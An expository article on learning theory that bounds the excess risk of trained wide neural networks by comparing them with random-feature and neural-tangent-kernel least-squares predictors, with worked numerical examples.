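# Excess risk of trained neural networks compared with random-feature and kernel least-squares predictors

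## The prediction problem and the predictors being compared

Regression is the task of predicting a number from an input after seeing examples. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which a computer tunes step by step until the predictions on the examples are nearly correct. It is hard to work out directly how well the network will predict on new inputs, because the weights enter the function non-linearly and no closed formula gives their tuned values. For very wide networks, the error can be bounded indirectly. If the tuning moves each weight only a little, the finished network stays close to a much simpler predictor, least squares on fixed features, whose error statisticians have long known how to bound. Combining that bound with one on the distance between the two predictors bounds the network's error.

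### Risk and excess risk

The data are n independent examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n) from one unknown probability distribution ρ. Each input x is a list of d numbers and each label y is a single number. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, follow the usual convention: inputs have length 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1. They measure a predictor f by its population risk, half the expected squared error on a fresh example:

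L(f) = ½ E[(y − f(x))²].

Nobody can compute L(f), since ρ is unknown. Training works on the empirical risk instead, which is the same average over the n examples at hand:

L_S(f) = (1/2n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)².

The best possible predictor under squared loss is the regression function f_ρ(x) = E[y | x], the average label given the input. To see by how much any other predictor falls short of it, add and subtract f_ρ(x) inside the square:

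(y − f)² = (y − f_ρ)² + 2(y − f_ρ)(f_ρ − f) + (f_ρ − f)².

Now fix x and average over y. The difference y − f_ρ(x) averages to zero by the definition of f_ρ, so the middle term drops out. Averaging over x as well, and halving, leaves

L(f) − L(f_ρ) = ½ ‖f − f_ρ‖², where ‖g‖² = E[g(x)²].

The left side is the excess risk. L(f_ρ) itself is half the variance of the noise in the labels, which no predictor can remove. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.3 and a predictor is off by 0.1 at every input. Its risk is then 0.045 + 0.005 = 0.05, and only the 0.005 is excess. (Conventions differ here. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, leave out the factor ½, so an excess risk in their notation is twice as large.)

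The method works because excess risk is half the squared distance to f_ρ, and distances obey the triangle inequality. If the network lies within A of some simpler predictor, and that predictor lies within B of f_ρ, then the network's excess risk is at most ½(A + B)², which is at most A² + B². Actual proofs use more than one intermediate predictor. For instance, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into four terms.

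### The two-layer network and gradient descent

A two-layer network of width m is the function

f_W(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x), with r running from 1 to m.

Each of the m terms is a neuron. It takes the inner product of the input x with its d hidden weights w_r, applies the ReLU activation function σ(t) = max(t, 0), and multiplies the result by an output weight a_r. The neuron is active on x when w_r·x is positive and contributes nothing otherwise. W denotes all m(d + 1) weights.

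Before training, the hidden weights start as random draws from a standard Gaussian, and each output weight starts at +1 or −1, chosen at random. Theorists often arrange the neurons in pairs with identical hidden weights and opposite output weights, so that each pair cancels and the untrained network outputs exactly zero for every input. This removes the initial output from the algebra and otherwise changes little.

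Gradient descent then repeats one update,

W(k + 1) = W(k) − η ∇L_S(W(k)),

where the gradient ∇L_S lists the derivatives of the empirical risk with respect to every weight and η is the step size. After T steps the product ηT, the training time, measures how far training has gone. Stochastic gradient descent uses one random example per step in place of all n. Some papers let the step size shrink to zero and study the continuous-time limit, gradient flow, which has cleaner formulas.

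The empirical risk is not convex in W, because a_r multiplies a kinked function of w_r. As a result, there is no simple formula for where gradient descent ends up.

### Two ways of freezing the features

The bluntest simplification is to leave the hidden weights at their random starting values and train only the output coefficients. This is the random-feature model,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r c_r σ(w_r·x),

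with coefficients c_r to fit. The numbers σ(w_r·x)/√m are its features. They are non-linear in x, so the model can still bend, but it is linear in what training changes, and fitting it is ordinary least squares.

A less drastic simplification keeps every weight trainable but replaces the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting point:

f_lin(x; W) = f_{W(0)}(x) + ∇f_{W(0)}(x)·(W − W(0)).

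This is the linearised network. The entries of ∇f_{W(0)}(x) are called the tangent features. For a two-layer network, the derivative with respect to a_r is σ(w_r·x)/√m, which is the random feature from before. The derivative with respect to w_r is a_r σ'(w_r·x) x/√m, where σ' equals 1 if the neuron is active on x and 0 if not. So the linearised network has the m random features plus another md features, each of which is a scaled coordinate of the input when its neuron is active and 0 otherwise.

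Training the random-feature model is exactly the same as training only the output layer of the real network. The linearised network is an approximation, and it is accurate only if the tangent features change little during training, which roughly means that the weights stay near W(0).

### Kernels, the RKHS and kernel least squares

Both simplified models have the form f(x) = c·φ(x), with fixed features φ and trainable coefficients c. (For the linearised network, c is the displacement W − W(0) and the starting output is zero, thanks to the pairing.) One step of gradient descent changes c by −(η/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) φ(x_i). The prediction at any input x therefore changes by

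−(η/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) φ(x)·φ(x_i).

The predictions depend on the features only through their inner products, so it is enough to know the finite-width kernel K_m(x, x') = φ(x)·φ(x'). For each pair of inputs, K_m measures how strongly an error at one changes the prediction at the other. As the width grows, K_m converges to a kernel K that does not depend on the random draw. When φ consists of the tangent features of a network, K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

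Every kernel defines a space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The space consists of all finite sums f = Σ_j c_j K(·, z_j), with squared norm Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j K(z_i, z_j), together with the limits of such sums in this norm. When there are finitely many features, the norm of f is the length of the shortest vector of feature coefficients that produces f. The norm bounds the function's values, since |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖_K √K(x, x), and by the same argument it limits how much f can vary between inputs with similar features.

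Kernel least squares fits the data in this space while keeping the norm in check. One way to do so is a ridge penalty: minimise L_S(g) + (λ/2)‖g‖_K² over the RKHS. The solution is g(x) = Σ_i α_i K(x, x_i), and the n coefficients come from a linear system,

α = (G + nλI)⁻¹ y,

where G is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs and y is the vector of labels. However many features lie behind the kernel, there are only n numbers to find.

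Early stopping has no penalty. It starts from g_0 = 0, applies the kernel form of gradient descent,

g_{k+1}(x) = g_k(x) − (η/n) Σ_i (g_k(x_i) − y_i) K(x, x_i),

and halts after T steps. Along an eigenvector of G/n with eigenvalue μ, ridge regression fits a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of the labels, while early stopping fits 1 − (1 − ημ)^T. The two procedures regularise by similar amounts when λ is about 1/(ηT). With η = 1, T = 100 and λ = 0.01, a direction with μ = 0.001 gets 9.5% of its fit from early stopping and 9.1% from ridge. At μ = 0.1 the figures are above 99.99% and 91%, so early stopping is less hard on the directions it does fit. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, took this ordering as a theoretical motive for stopping early: training fits the large-eigenvalue directions first, and in the remaining ones noise tends to make up more of what is left to fit.

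Early stopping is the natural choice for comparison with a trained network, since both procedures run for the same time ηT. Misiakiewicz and Montanari's lectures nonetheless study the ridge path, for which the algebra is easier. How much to regularise depends on two exponents, one for the smoothness of f_ρ relative to the kernel and one for the kernel's capacity.

### One entry of the tangent kernel, by hand

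For the two-layer network the inner product of tangent features splits into two sums:

K_m(x, x') = (1/m) Σ_r σ(w_r·x) σ(w_r·x') + (x·x') (1/m) Σ_r a_r² σ'(w_r·x) σ'(w_r·x').

The first sum comes from the output weights and is the whole kernel of the random-feature model. The rest comes from the hidden weights. Each sum is an average over neurons, so by the law of large numbers it tends to an expectation over one random neuron w. With a_r² = 1,

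K(x, x') = E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x')] + (x·x') E[σ'(w·x) σ'(w·x')].

For example, two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees have x·x' = ½. Only the part of w in their plane matters, and its direction is uniform around the circle.

The hidden-weight part is x·x' times the probability that the neuron is active on both inputs. The neuron is active on x when its direction lies within 90 degrees of x, so the directions that activate it form a half-circle centred on x. The same holds for x'. Since x and x' are 60 degrees apart, the two half-circles overlap in an arc of 120 degrees. The probability is therefore 120/360 = 1/3, and multiplying by x·x' = 1/2 gives 1/6, or 0.167.

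The output-weight part weights the same arc by how strongly the neuron responds. If the planar part of w has length R and makes an angle φ with x, the product of the two responses is R² cos φ cos(φ − θ), with θ the angle between the inputs. The mean of R² is 2 for a two-dimensional Gaussian. Integrating over the arc gives

(1/2π) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ],

which is 0.304 at θ = 60 degrees. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* lists the same closed forms, after Cho and Saul, in its 2019 appendix on ReLU kernels.

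The kernel entry is therefore 0.304 + 0.167 = 0.471. An input paired with itself gives ½ + ½ = 1.

A finite network only approximates this. Suppose x = (1, 0), x' = (0.5, 0.866), and the network has three neurons with hidden weights (1.2, 0.4), (−0.5, 1.0) and (0.3, −1.1). Only the first neuron is active on both inputs, with responses 1.2 and 0.946. The output-weight average is 1.136/3 = 0.379, the hidden-weight part happens to match its infinite-width value of 0.167, and the entry is their sum, 0.545. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons. For example, the fraction active on both inputs has a standard deviation of 0.047 with 100 independent neurons and 0.0047 with 10,000.

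The kernel depends on which weights are trained and how large they are at initialization. In their work on smooth activations, Zhou and colleagues fix the output weights and train only the hidden layers, so for two layers the output-weight part of the kernel would disappear. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties*, train both layers but start the output weights at an adjustable size s, which multiplies the hidden-weight part by s². If s shrinks as the network widens, the hidden-weight part goes to zero, leaving only the random-feature kernel. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues gave a recursion that multiplies the kernel of the shallower network by the average of σ'σ' and then adds the average of σσ. The two-layer formula is the first step of this recursion, starting from x·x'.

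*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) expands the same two averages for high-dimensional inputs, where the cosine between distinct samples is close to zero. Their sum is K(x, x') ≈ 0.159 + (x·x')/2, plus a quadratic term that is small when the cosine is small. For typical pairs of such inputs, this kernel is therefore nearly a constant plus a linear function, and any curvature comes from the small remainder.

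### How the comparison arose

Rahimi and Recht (2007) introduced random features in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* to save computing time when applying kernel methods to datasets too large for an n × n matrix. To approximate a chosen kernel, they drew random cosine features whose inner products equal it on average, then ran ridge regression on them. On a census regression task with 18,000 examples, 500 such features reached 5% error in 36 seconds, compared with 9% in 13 minutes for a standard kernel machine. Their argument did not involve neural networks.

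The reason to bring networks in came from a failure of the older theory. Classical bounds limit the gap between training and test error by the capacity of the class of functions the model can express, and for neural networks capacity grows with the number of weights. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They trained standard networks on the true labels, then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. Without data augmentation or weight decay, the accuracies in per cent were:

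| Network | Weights | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Within each row, both labellings use the same architecture and optimiser and give nearly the same training error, but replacing the true labels reduces test accuracy to chance. A bound that depends only on the architecture has to cover both cases, so it cannot guarantee a gap much below 90 percentage points. The number of weights does not rank the networks correctly either, since the network with the most weights is among the worst on the true labels.

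Zhang and colleagues also showed that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs. The construction projects the inputs onto a line (d weights) and places one neuron's threshold just before each projected point (n weights). Each neuron then outputs zero on all earlier points, so the n output weights can correct the fit one point at a time. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that perfectly fitted the same random labels still differed substantially on unseen images.

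Kernel methods can also memorise their training labels, which made them a promising comparison. If G is invertible, kernel least squares without a penalty fits any labels, yet its error bounds depend on norms rather than the number of features. In the earlier example of two inputs at 60 degrees, fitting the labels (1, 1) needs a function of squared norm 2/(1 + 0.471) = 1.36, while fitting (1, −1) needs 2/(1 − 0.471) = 3.78. Both fits are perfect and use the same kernel, so counting weights would not distinguish them. The number of parameters can also matter little in ordinary linear regression. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, fitted noisy samples with polynomials and found that, once there were more coefficients than samples, adding more hardly changed the test error. This is because gradient descent from zero picks the solution with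 the smallest coefficients.

However, appealing to small norms can fail to explain good prediction. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that many recent explanations call low-norm solutions "simple" without a theorem linking low norm to good prediction. Such theorems do exist for kernel least squares, but they require f_ρ itself to have a small kernel norm or be close to a function that does. This is an explicit, substantive assumption about the problem rather than a general preference for simplicity.

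In 2018, Jacot and colleagues proved that infinitely wide networks behave like kernel methods. In the infinite-width limit, the tangent kernel is deterministic at the start of training and then stays constant, so the network follows kernel gradient descent exactly. Their theorem gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't tell us how closely a network of any particular width follows the kernel method. A year later, E and colleagues published one of the first finite-width comparisons. They proved that a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network, with both layers trained, stays uniformly close throughout training to the random-feature model with the same initial hidden weights. Such a network can fit any random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had observed, but E and colleagues guarantee good prediction, with early stopping, only for target functions in the appropriate RKHS.

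## Choosing the comparison model and splitting the error

The first step in a proof of this kind is to choose either the random-feature model or the linearised network as the comparison model. The network's initial scaling affects how fast each layer learns, and therefore which of the two models the trained network stays close to.

### Random features or all tangent features

E and colleagues chose the random-feature model. Their network has no factor 1/√m in front: it is the plain sum Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x), with hidden weights drawn from the unit sphere and output weights starting at +s or −s. Their Theorem 3.3 puts a number on how close the network stays to that model under gradient flow. It assumes s ≤ 1 and a very wide network. With high probability over the initial draw, the two predictions then differ, at any input and any time, by at most a constant times

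(1/λ_min) (1/√m + s + √m s³).

Here λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of random-feature kernel values between training inputs, divided by n.

The proof tracks both predictors during training. At each moment, each predictor's output changes by a kernel-weighted sum of its current training errors. The two outputs separate because the kernels differ, and then separate further because the training errors also begin to differ.

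The kernels differ mainly by the hidden-weight part, which has size s². Training errors shrink at a rate proportional to mλ_min, so the difference has a time of about 1/(mλ_min) in which to build up. Predictions move at a speed proportional to m, which cancels the m and leaves 1/λ_min. Finally, the effect is proportional to the training errors at the start. The labels are at most 1 in size and the untrained output is a sum of m random terms of size s, so these errors are of order 1 + √m s. Multiplying everything gives

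s²(1 + √m s)/λ_min = (s² + √m s³)/λ_min.

The term √m s³ is therefore the effect of the hidden-weight kernel on the network's random initial output. The s in the theorem is an upper bound on s², and the 1/√m term allows for the small movement of the features during training.

The size of the bracket depends heavily on s:

| Initial output weights s | Bracket at m = 10,000 | Bracket at m = 100,000,000 |
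|---|---|---|
| 1/√m | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| m^(−1/4) | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| m^(−1/6) | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 101 | 10,001 |

The bound goes to zero with width only if s shrinks faster than m^(−1/6). At s = 1/√m, the starting output is about as large as the labels, the hidden-weight part of the kernel is only 1/m, and the bound is of order 1/(λ_min √m).

The factor 1/λ_min is at least n, since λ_min is at most 1/n. The printed proof also omits a factor of 1/λ_min² in the last line of its estimate for the drifting training errors. At s = 1/√m, the width that the theorem already assumes is enough to absorb this missing factor. The m^(−1/6) threshold is also unchanged. For larger s, though, the proof supports a worse dependence on λ_min than the theorem states.

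Not every wide network with a starting output of ordinary size behaves like random features. Taking s = 1/√m gives the same starting function as output weights of ±1 with a factor 1/√m in front, but the two networks train differently. Moving the factor into the output weights multiplies the output layer's effective step size by m and leaves the hidden layer's unchanged. In E and colleagues' set-up, the output layer therefore fits the data before the hidden weights matter.

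With the factor in front, both layers contribute at the same order. For the two inputs at 60 degrees, the hidden-weight part makes up 35% of the kernel entry, and a random-feature model would miss it at any width. Nguyen and Mücke (2023) use this scaling in *How many Neurons do we need?*. They train both layers and a bias for each neuron, starting the output weights at ±τ for a constant τ. The hidden-weight part then carries a factor τ² that does not shrink with width, and they compare the network with all the tangent features. Zhou and colleagues fix the output weights and compare with only the hidden layers' tangent features.

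Random features are the right comparison when nearly all the learning happens in the output layer. A network that stays close to a random-feature model also has its weaknesses, including a lower bound on the error that E and colleagues prove for some target functions.

### Four gaps between the network and the regression function

With all tangent features as the comparison, the remaining task is to get from the trained network f_{W(T)} to the regression function f_ρ. Zhou and colleagues, in their paper on deep ReLU networks, place three predictors in between:

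- f_lin, the linearised network evaluated at the real network's final weights W(T);
- g^m_T, the result of T steps of kernel gradient descent with the finite-width kernel K_m, starting from zero;
- g_T, the result of the same T steps with the limiting kernel K.

The difference between f_{W(T)} and f_ρ is then a sum of four differences:

f_{W(T)} − f_ρ = (f_{W(T)} − f_lin) + (f_lin − g^m_T) + (g^m_T − g_T) + (g_T − f_ρ).

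The square of a sum of four numbers is at most four times the sum of their squares. The excess risk is half the mean squared difference, so it is at most twice the sum of the four mean squared gaps.

| Gap | Between | Cause | What makes it small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearisation gap | f_{W(T)} and f_lin | The network is not linear in its weights | Width |
| Trajectory gap | f_lin and g^m_T | The weights W(T) come from training the real network | Width |
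| Kernel gap | g^m_T and g_T | K_m depends on the random initial weights | Width |
| Statistical gap | g_T and f_ρ | The data are noisy and finite, and training stops early | More data and a good stopping time |

f_lin and g^m_T are easy to confuse because both are linear in the same features. g^m_T is the linearised network trained on its own, while f_lin is the linear formula evaluated with the weights of the trained real network.

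A model with one weight and one training example has all four gaps. Let the network's output be (w² − 1)/2, starting at w = 1, where the output is 0 and the derivative is 1. The linearised network is then w − 1, and K_m = 1. Suppose that the limiting kernel is 1.1, and that the label is 0.3, of which 0.28 is the regression function and 0.02 is noise. Two steps with η = 0.5 give:

| Predictor | Output | Minus the next row |
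|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.2562 | 0.0264 |
| f_lin | 0.2298 | 0.0048 |
| g^m_T | 0.2250 | −0.0143 |
| g_T | 0.2393 | −0.0408 |
| Regression function | 0.2800 | |

After the first step, f_lin and g^m_T were both 0.15, because both used the derivative at the starting weight. They first differed at the second step, when the network had a new derivative and a different training error.

The network's squared error here is 0.00057, while four times the sum of the squared gaps is 0.0103, or 18 times as much. Some of the gaps have opposite signs and cancel, which the inequality does not account for. The constants in such bounds are therefore poor guides to a particular network's error, and the bounds are useful mainly for showing how each gap scales with m, n and ηT.

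This split is useful because f_ρ appears only in the statistical gap. The other three gaps concern the network and its kernels, whatever function the data come from. In their paper on smooth activations, Zhou and colleagues use this to turn any bound on the excess risk of kernel gradient descent with K into a bound for the network by adding the other gaps.

Zhou and colleagues' bounds on the three width-dependent gaps also avoid the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. Because they stop training after T steps, their bounds depend on the training time ηT instead. E and colleagues' bound holds for unlimited training, but this requires a factor that depends on λ_min, which corresponds to the direction in the data that is hardest to fit. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that λ_min tends to zero as the training set grows, which makes assumptions about it hard to justify.

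Splitting the error for stochastic gradient descent requires one more predictor. Zhou and colleagues obtain it by running kernel descent with K_m on the same random sequence of examples as the network, then compare it with ordinary kernel descent on the full data. Given the past steps, the noise in each stochastic gradient averages to zero, and the difference between the two kernel predictors adds an error of about the step size η.

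### Statistics with the random kernel or with its limit

Earlier proofs for two-layer networks did the statistical analysis without first passing to the limiting kernel. *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime* (Nitanda and Suzuki, 2020) studies networks with smooth activations trained on each example once, while Nguyen and Mücke study full gradient descent. Both bound the error of g^m_T within the random RKHS of K_m. Nguyen and Mücke therefore split the error into three parts: the linearisation gap, the trajectory gap, and the distance from g^m_T directly to f_ρ.

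To bound that distance, both proofs use a predictor h^m from the same random RKHS, fitted to the distribution ρ instead of the sample. Nitanda and Suzuki obtain h^m by minimizing the population risk with a ridge penalty, and Nguyen and Mücke obtain it by running gradient descent on the population risk. Since h^m has no sampling noise, the distance from g^m_T to h^m measures the sampling error, and the distance from h^m to f_ρ measures how well functions in the random RKHS can approximate f_ρ.

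The sampling error depends on the effective dimension of K_m,

N_m(λ) = Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + λ),

where the μ_i are the eigenvalues of the operator that takes a function f to E[K_m(·, x) f(x)], averaging over inputs. The sum roughly counts the eigenvalues larger than λ, and in early stopping 1/(ηT) plays the part of λ. With eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and λ = 0.05, for example, the effective dimension is 0.95 + 0.67 + 0.17 = 1.79.

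The theorem's assumptions are about the limiting kernel K, with effective dimension N(λ), but K_m has different eigenvalues. This does not matter in the worst case, where the capacity exponent γ is 1, because the argument uses only the fact that the eigenvalues of any bounded kernel have a bounded sum. The faster rates for γ below 1 require a proof that N_m(λ), the effective dimension of K_m, grows no faster than N(λ).

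Rudi and Rosasco (2016), in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, gave such a proof for kernels that are averages over independent random features. *Random feature approximation for general spectral methods* (2023), the companion paper from which Nguyen and Mücke take their statistical bound, makes the same assumption about the kernel. Two-layer networks satisfy it because their K_m is an average of m terms, one per neuron, and each term depends only on that neuron's initial weights. The terms are independent with mean K, so standard inequalities for sums of independent variables bound the difference between K_m and K.

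In a deep network the terms are no longer independent. Let o(x) be the output of the layer below the last hidden layer. For ReLU, the part of K_m that comes from the last hidden layer is

(o(x)·o(x')) (2/m) Σ_r σ'(w_r·o(x)) σ'(w_r·o(x')).

Every term contains the same random o. Fixing the earlier layers makes the terms independent again, but their mean is then a kernel built from that particular o instead of K. The problem is worse for the features of earlier layers, because their derivatives also pass through all the later weights.

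Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing g^m_T with g_T directly. They bound the largest difference between the two predictions by the largest difference between the two kernels, times a power of the training time. The statistical analysis then involves only K, which is not random, and existing theorems for kernel descent apply unchanged.

The older route is probably not closed to deep networks, however. Suppose K_m and K differ by at most ε at every pair of inputs, with ε smaller than λ. The two operators then differ by at most ε in norm, and so do their traces, and a short calculation gives

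N_m(λ) ≤ [N(λ) + (ε/λ)(1 + N(λ))] / (1 − ε/λ).

With ε = λ/10, the right side is about 1.22 N(λ) + 0.11. Uniform closeness of the kernels, which Zhou and colleagues already prove, would therefore bound the effective dimension without requiring the neurons to be independent.

For two-layer networks, the older route still has the advantage of needing fewer neurons. It only requires the random RKHS to be about as good for learning as the limiting one, whereas the direct comparison requires the two kernels to be so close that the predictions agree to within the statistical error even after the training time has magnified the kernels' difference.

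### Starting from the zero function

Kernel gradient descent starts from the zero function, so the comparison is simplest if the network does too. Symmetric initialisation achieves this by pairing each neuron with one that has the same input weights and the opposite output weight, so that their outputs cancel. In a two-layer network, this doesn't change the limiting kernel, because the kernel depends on the output weights only through their squares.

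There are now only m/2 independent neurons, so K_m is a noisier estimate of K. With 100 neurons, the fraction active on both inputs at 60 degrees has a standard deviation of 0.067 instead of 0.047. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) uses this initialisation but treats all m neurons as independent in its analysis, which affects the results only by constant factors like this one.

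Nguyen and Mücke, as well as Zhou and colleagues, describe the symmetry as a simplification that one could drop by accepting an additional error term. That term can be large. With Gaussian hidden weights, output weights of ±1 and no pairing, the untrained two-layer network's output has a standard deviation of 0.71 at each input, while the labels lie between −1 and 1. Kernel descent from this start keeps the random function f_0 and fits only the differences y − f_0(x), so it has to learn f_ρ − f_0, which can be much rougher than f_ρ.

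*On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) analyses this case and concludes that, in the kernel regime, the usual non-zero initial output leads to poor generalisation, especially when the inputs have many dimensions. The optimal rates therefore apply to networks initialised differently from most networks used in practice.

The symmetry has another drawback in deep networks. In both of their papers, Zhou and colleagues pair neurons only in the last hidden layer. A small change to a weight in an earlier layer alters the input to both neurons in a pair equally, so their contributions to the output still cancel. The derivative of the output with respect to every earlier weight is therefore exactly zero at initialization, for every input. Only the last hidden layer has non-zero tangent features, because the weights there can change one neuron in a pair without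 changing the other.

The comparison kernel is then that of a network whose earlier layers keep their random initial weights. In the real network, these layers do move. The twins' opposite output weights push them in opposite directions, so they differ after the first step and the derivatives for the earlier layers are no longer zero. But the theorems show that, at sufficient width, this movement has almost no effect on the predictions. They do not account for any benefit from what the earlier layers learn.

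The missing layers change the shape of the kernel as well as its size. Consider inputs at 60 degrees in a ReLU network with two hidden layers, fixed output weights and the factor √(2/m) that Zhou and colleagues put in each layer. The last hidden layer contributes 0.431 to the ordinary tangent kernel and the first contributes 0.236. For an input paired with itself, each contributes 1, so dividing the total by 2 gives a similarity of 0.33 between the two inputs under the ordinary kernel. Their similarity is 0.43 under the kernel in the theorem. This difference may not affect the rate in n. Nguyen and Mücke cite a result of Bietti and Bach that deep fully connected ReLU kernels have the same eigenvalue decay as two-layer ones.

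A network's output can also start at zero without losing the earlier layers' contribution to the tangent kernel. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, make a second copy of the network with the same initial weights and take the difference of the two outputs, divided by √2. The outputs cancel at initialization, and each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so the kernel is unchanged in every layer. This doubles the number of weights and changes the architecture. The two copies have no connections between their hidden layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues' theorems are about a single fully connected network.

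## Bounding the distance between the network and its linearisation

The linearisation gap and the trajectory gap are both small if the tangent features barely change before the training errors vanish or training stops. The proof therefore compares how fast the features can change with how far the weights have to move.

### A condition for staying near the start

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, give a theorem of this kind for gradient flow. It uses three quantities:

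- r_0 is the length of the vector of initial training errors y_i − f_{W(0)}(x_i).
- κ is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix whose n rows are the tangent features of the training inputs. Whatever pattern the errors have, moving the weights one unit along the gradient shifts the predictions by at least κ in the direction of that pattern.
- H is the Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian. If the weights move a distance D, the Jacobian changes by at most HD.

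The square κ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of K_m values between training inputs, so it equals n times λ_min for the tangent kernel. Theorem 5.1 assumes

H r_0 < κ²/4.

Three conclusions then hold at every time t:

1. The empirical risk falls exponentially, L_S(W(t)) ≤ L_S(W(0)) exp(−κ²t/(2n)).
2. The weights stay within a distance 2r_0/κ of their starting values.
3. On new inputs, the network stays close to g^m_t, the linearised network trained on its own for the same time:

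‖f_{W(t)} − g^m_t‖ ≤ (4H_ρ/κ² + 180 D_ρ H κ_max²/κ⁵) r_0².

Here κ_max is the largest singular value of the Jacobian at initialisation. D_ρ is the size of the initial derivative and H_ρ is the derivative's Lipschitz constant, both averaged over the input distribution instead of the training set.

The weights move little because the kernel is stable and keeps reducing the errors, which in turn depends on the weights moving little. The proof avoids circularity by considering when the weights could first leave a ball of radius κ/(2H) around their starting values.

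Inside the ball, the Jacobian differs from its initial value by at most H · κ/(2H) = κ/2, so its smallest singular value is still at least κ/2. Let r be the current vector of training errors and J the current Jacobian. Gradient flow moves the weights at speed ‖Jᵀr‖/n and shrinks ‖r‖ at rate ‖Jᵀr‖²/(n‖r‖). Per unit of distance the weights travel, ‖r‖ therefore falls by ‖Jᵀr‖/‖r‖, which is at least κ/2. Since ‖r‖ starts at r_0, the weights can travel at most 2r_0/κ before the training errors reach zero.

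The assumption H r_0 < κ²/4 is equivalent to 2r_0/κ < κ/(2H), so the distance the weights can travel as the error falls to zero is less than the radius of the ball. The weights therefore never leave the ball, and both bounds hold for all time.

In the third conclusion, the first term is H_ρ times the squared distance (2r_0/κ)² and bounds the linearisation gap, while the second term bounds the trajectory gap. The kernel on the training inputs drifts by at most (5/2)κ_max H times the distance travelled, so the network's weights follow a slightly different path from those of the linearised network. Since both sets of training errors decay exponentially, the drift matters only for a time of about n/κ², and the difference between the paths stays bounded however long training lasts. The resulting second term has a factor of κ⁵ in its denominator, so halving κ multiplies the term by 32.

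### One weight and one training point

The following model has a single weight θ and an adjustable output scale α:

f(x; θ) = α(xθ + (xθ)²/2).

Training starts at θ = 0 and uses the single point x = 1, y = 1. The Jacobian is α(1 + θ), so κ = α and H = α. The initial error is r_0 = 1, so the condition becomes α < α²/4, or α > 4.

The linearised model is αxθ. Training stops it at θ = 1/α, and it predicts 2 at x = 2 whatever α is. For the full model, training stops where (1 + θ)² = 1 + 2/α:

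| α | Final θ | Kernel at x = 1, final over initial | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.732 | 3 | 2.54 |
| 10 | 0.0954 | 1.2 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 1.02 | 2.01 |

For large α, the model's prediction differs from the linearised prediction by about 1/α. If x = 2 is the only test input, the theorem's bound is 376/α. This has the right dependence on α, but at α = 100 the bound is 3.8, while the actual difference is 0.01. The theorem's condition is also stricter than necessary, since the model still fits its training point at α = 1.

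One can correct for part of the kernel's drift without using the full network. The kernel changes at a rate equal to the training error times another kernel with three arguments, which linearisation sets to zero. Bartlett and colleagues describe a hierarchy of better approximations, the first of which holds the three-argument kernel at its initial value. In the example with α = 10, the kernel at the training point goes from 100 to 120. The linearised model keeps it at 100, and the first correction brings it to α²√(1 + 4/α) ≈ 118.

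### Output scaling

The example does not depend on having many neurons. For any model whose output starts at zero, multiplying the output by α multiplies both κ and H by α and leaves r_0 unchanged. The condition becomes α > 4Hr_0/κ², with H and κ measured before scaling, so a large enough α always satisfies it as long as κ is positive. The scaled output is more sensitive to the weights, so they move only a distance of order 1/α, and the second-order term in the Taylor expansion is of order α · (1/α)² = 1/α.

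Chizat, Oyallon and Bach made this point in 2019 and called the resulting behaviour lazy training. Many kinds of models can train lazily, and changing a network's scale can determine whether it does.

Bartlett and colleagues work out the condition for a two-layer network with a smooth activation,

f_W(x) = (α/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x),

where training changes only the hidden weights and the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. Up to constants, and with at least as many examples as dimensions, κ is α√d, the initial error is √n, and H is α√(dn/m). The width enters through H. Each neuron's derivative carries a factor 1/√m, so a given total movement of the weights changes the Jacobian less in a wider network.

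For α = 1, the condition then requires md to be well above n², and the bound on the test gap becomes small only when m is well above n⁵/d⁴. With 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, and ignoring constants, these thresholds are 10,000 and 10 million neurons. If α is very large and the neurons come in cancelling pairs, md need only exceed n log n, or about 70 neurons in this example. The test gap still shrinks like 1/α.

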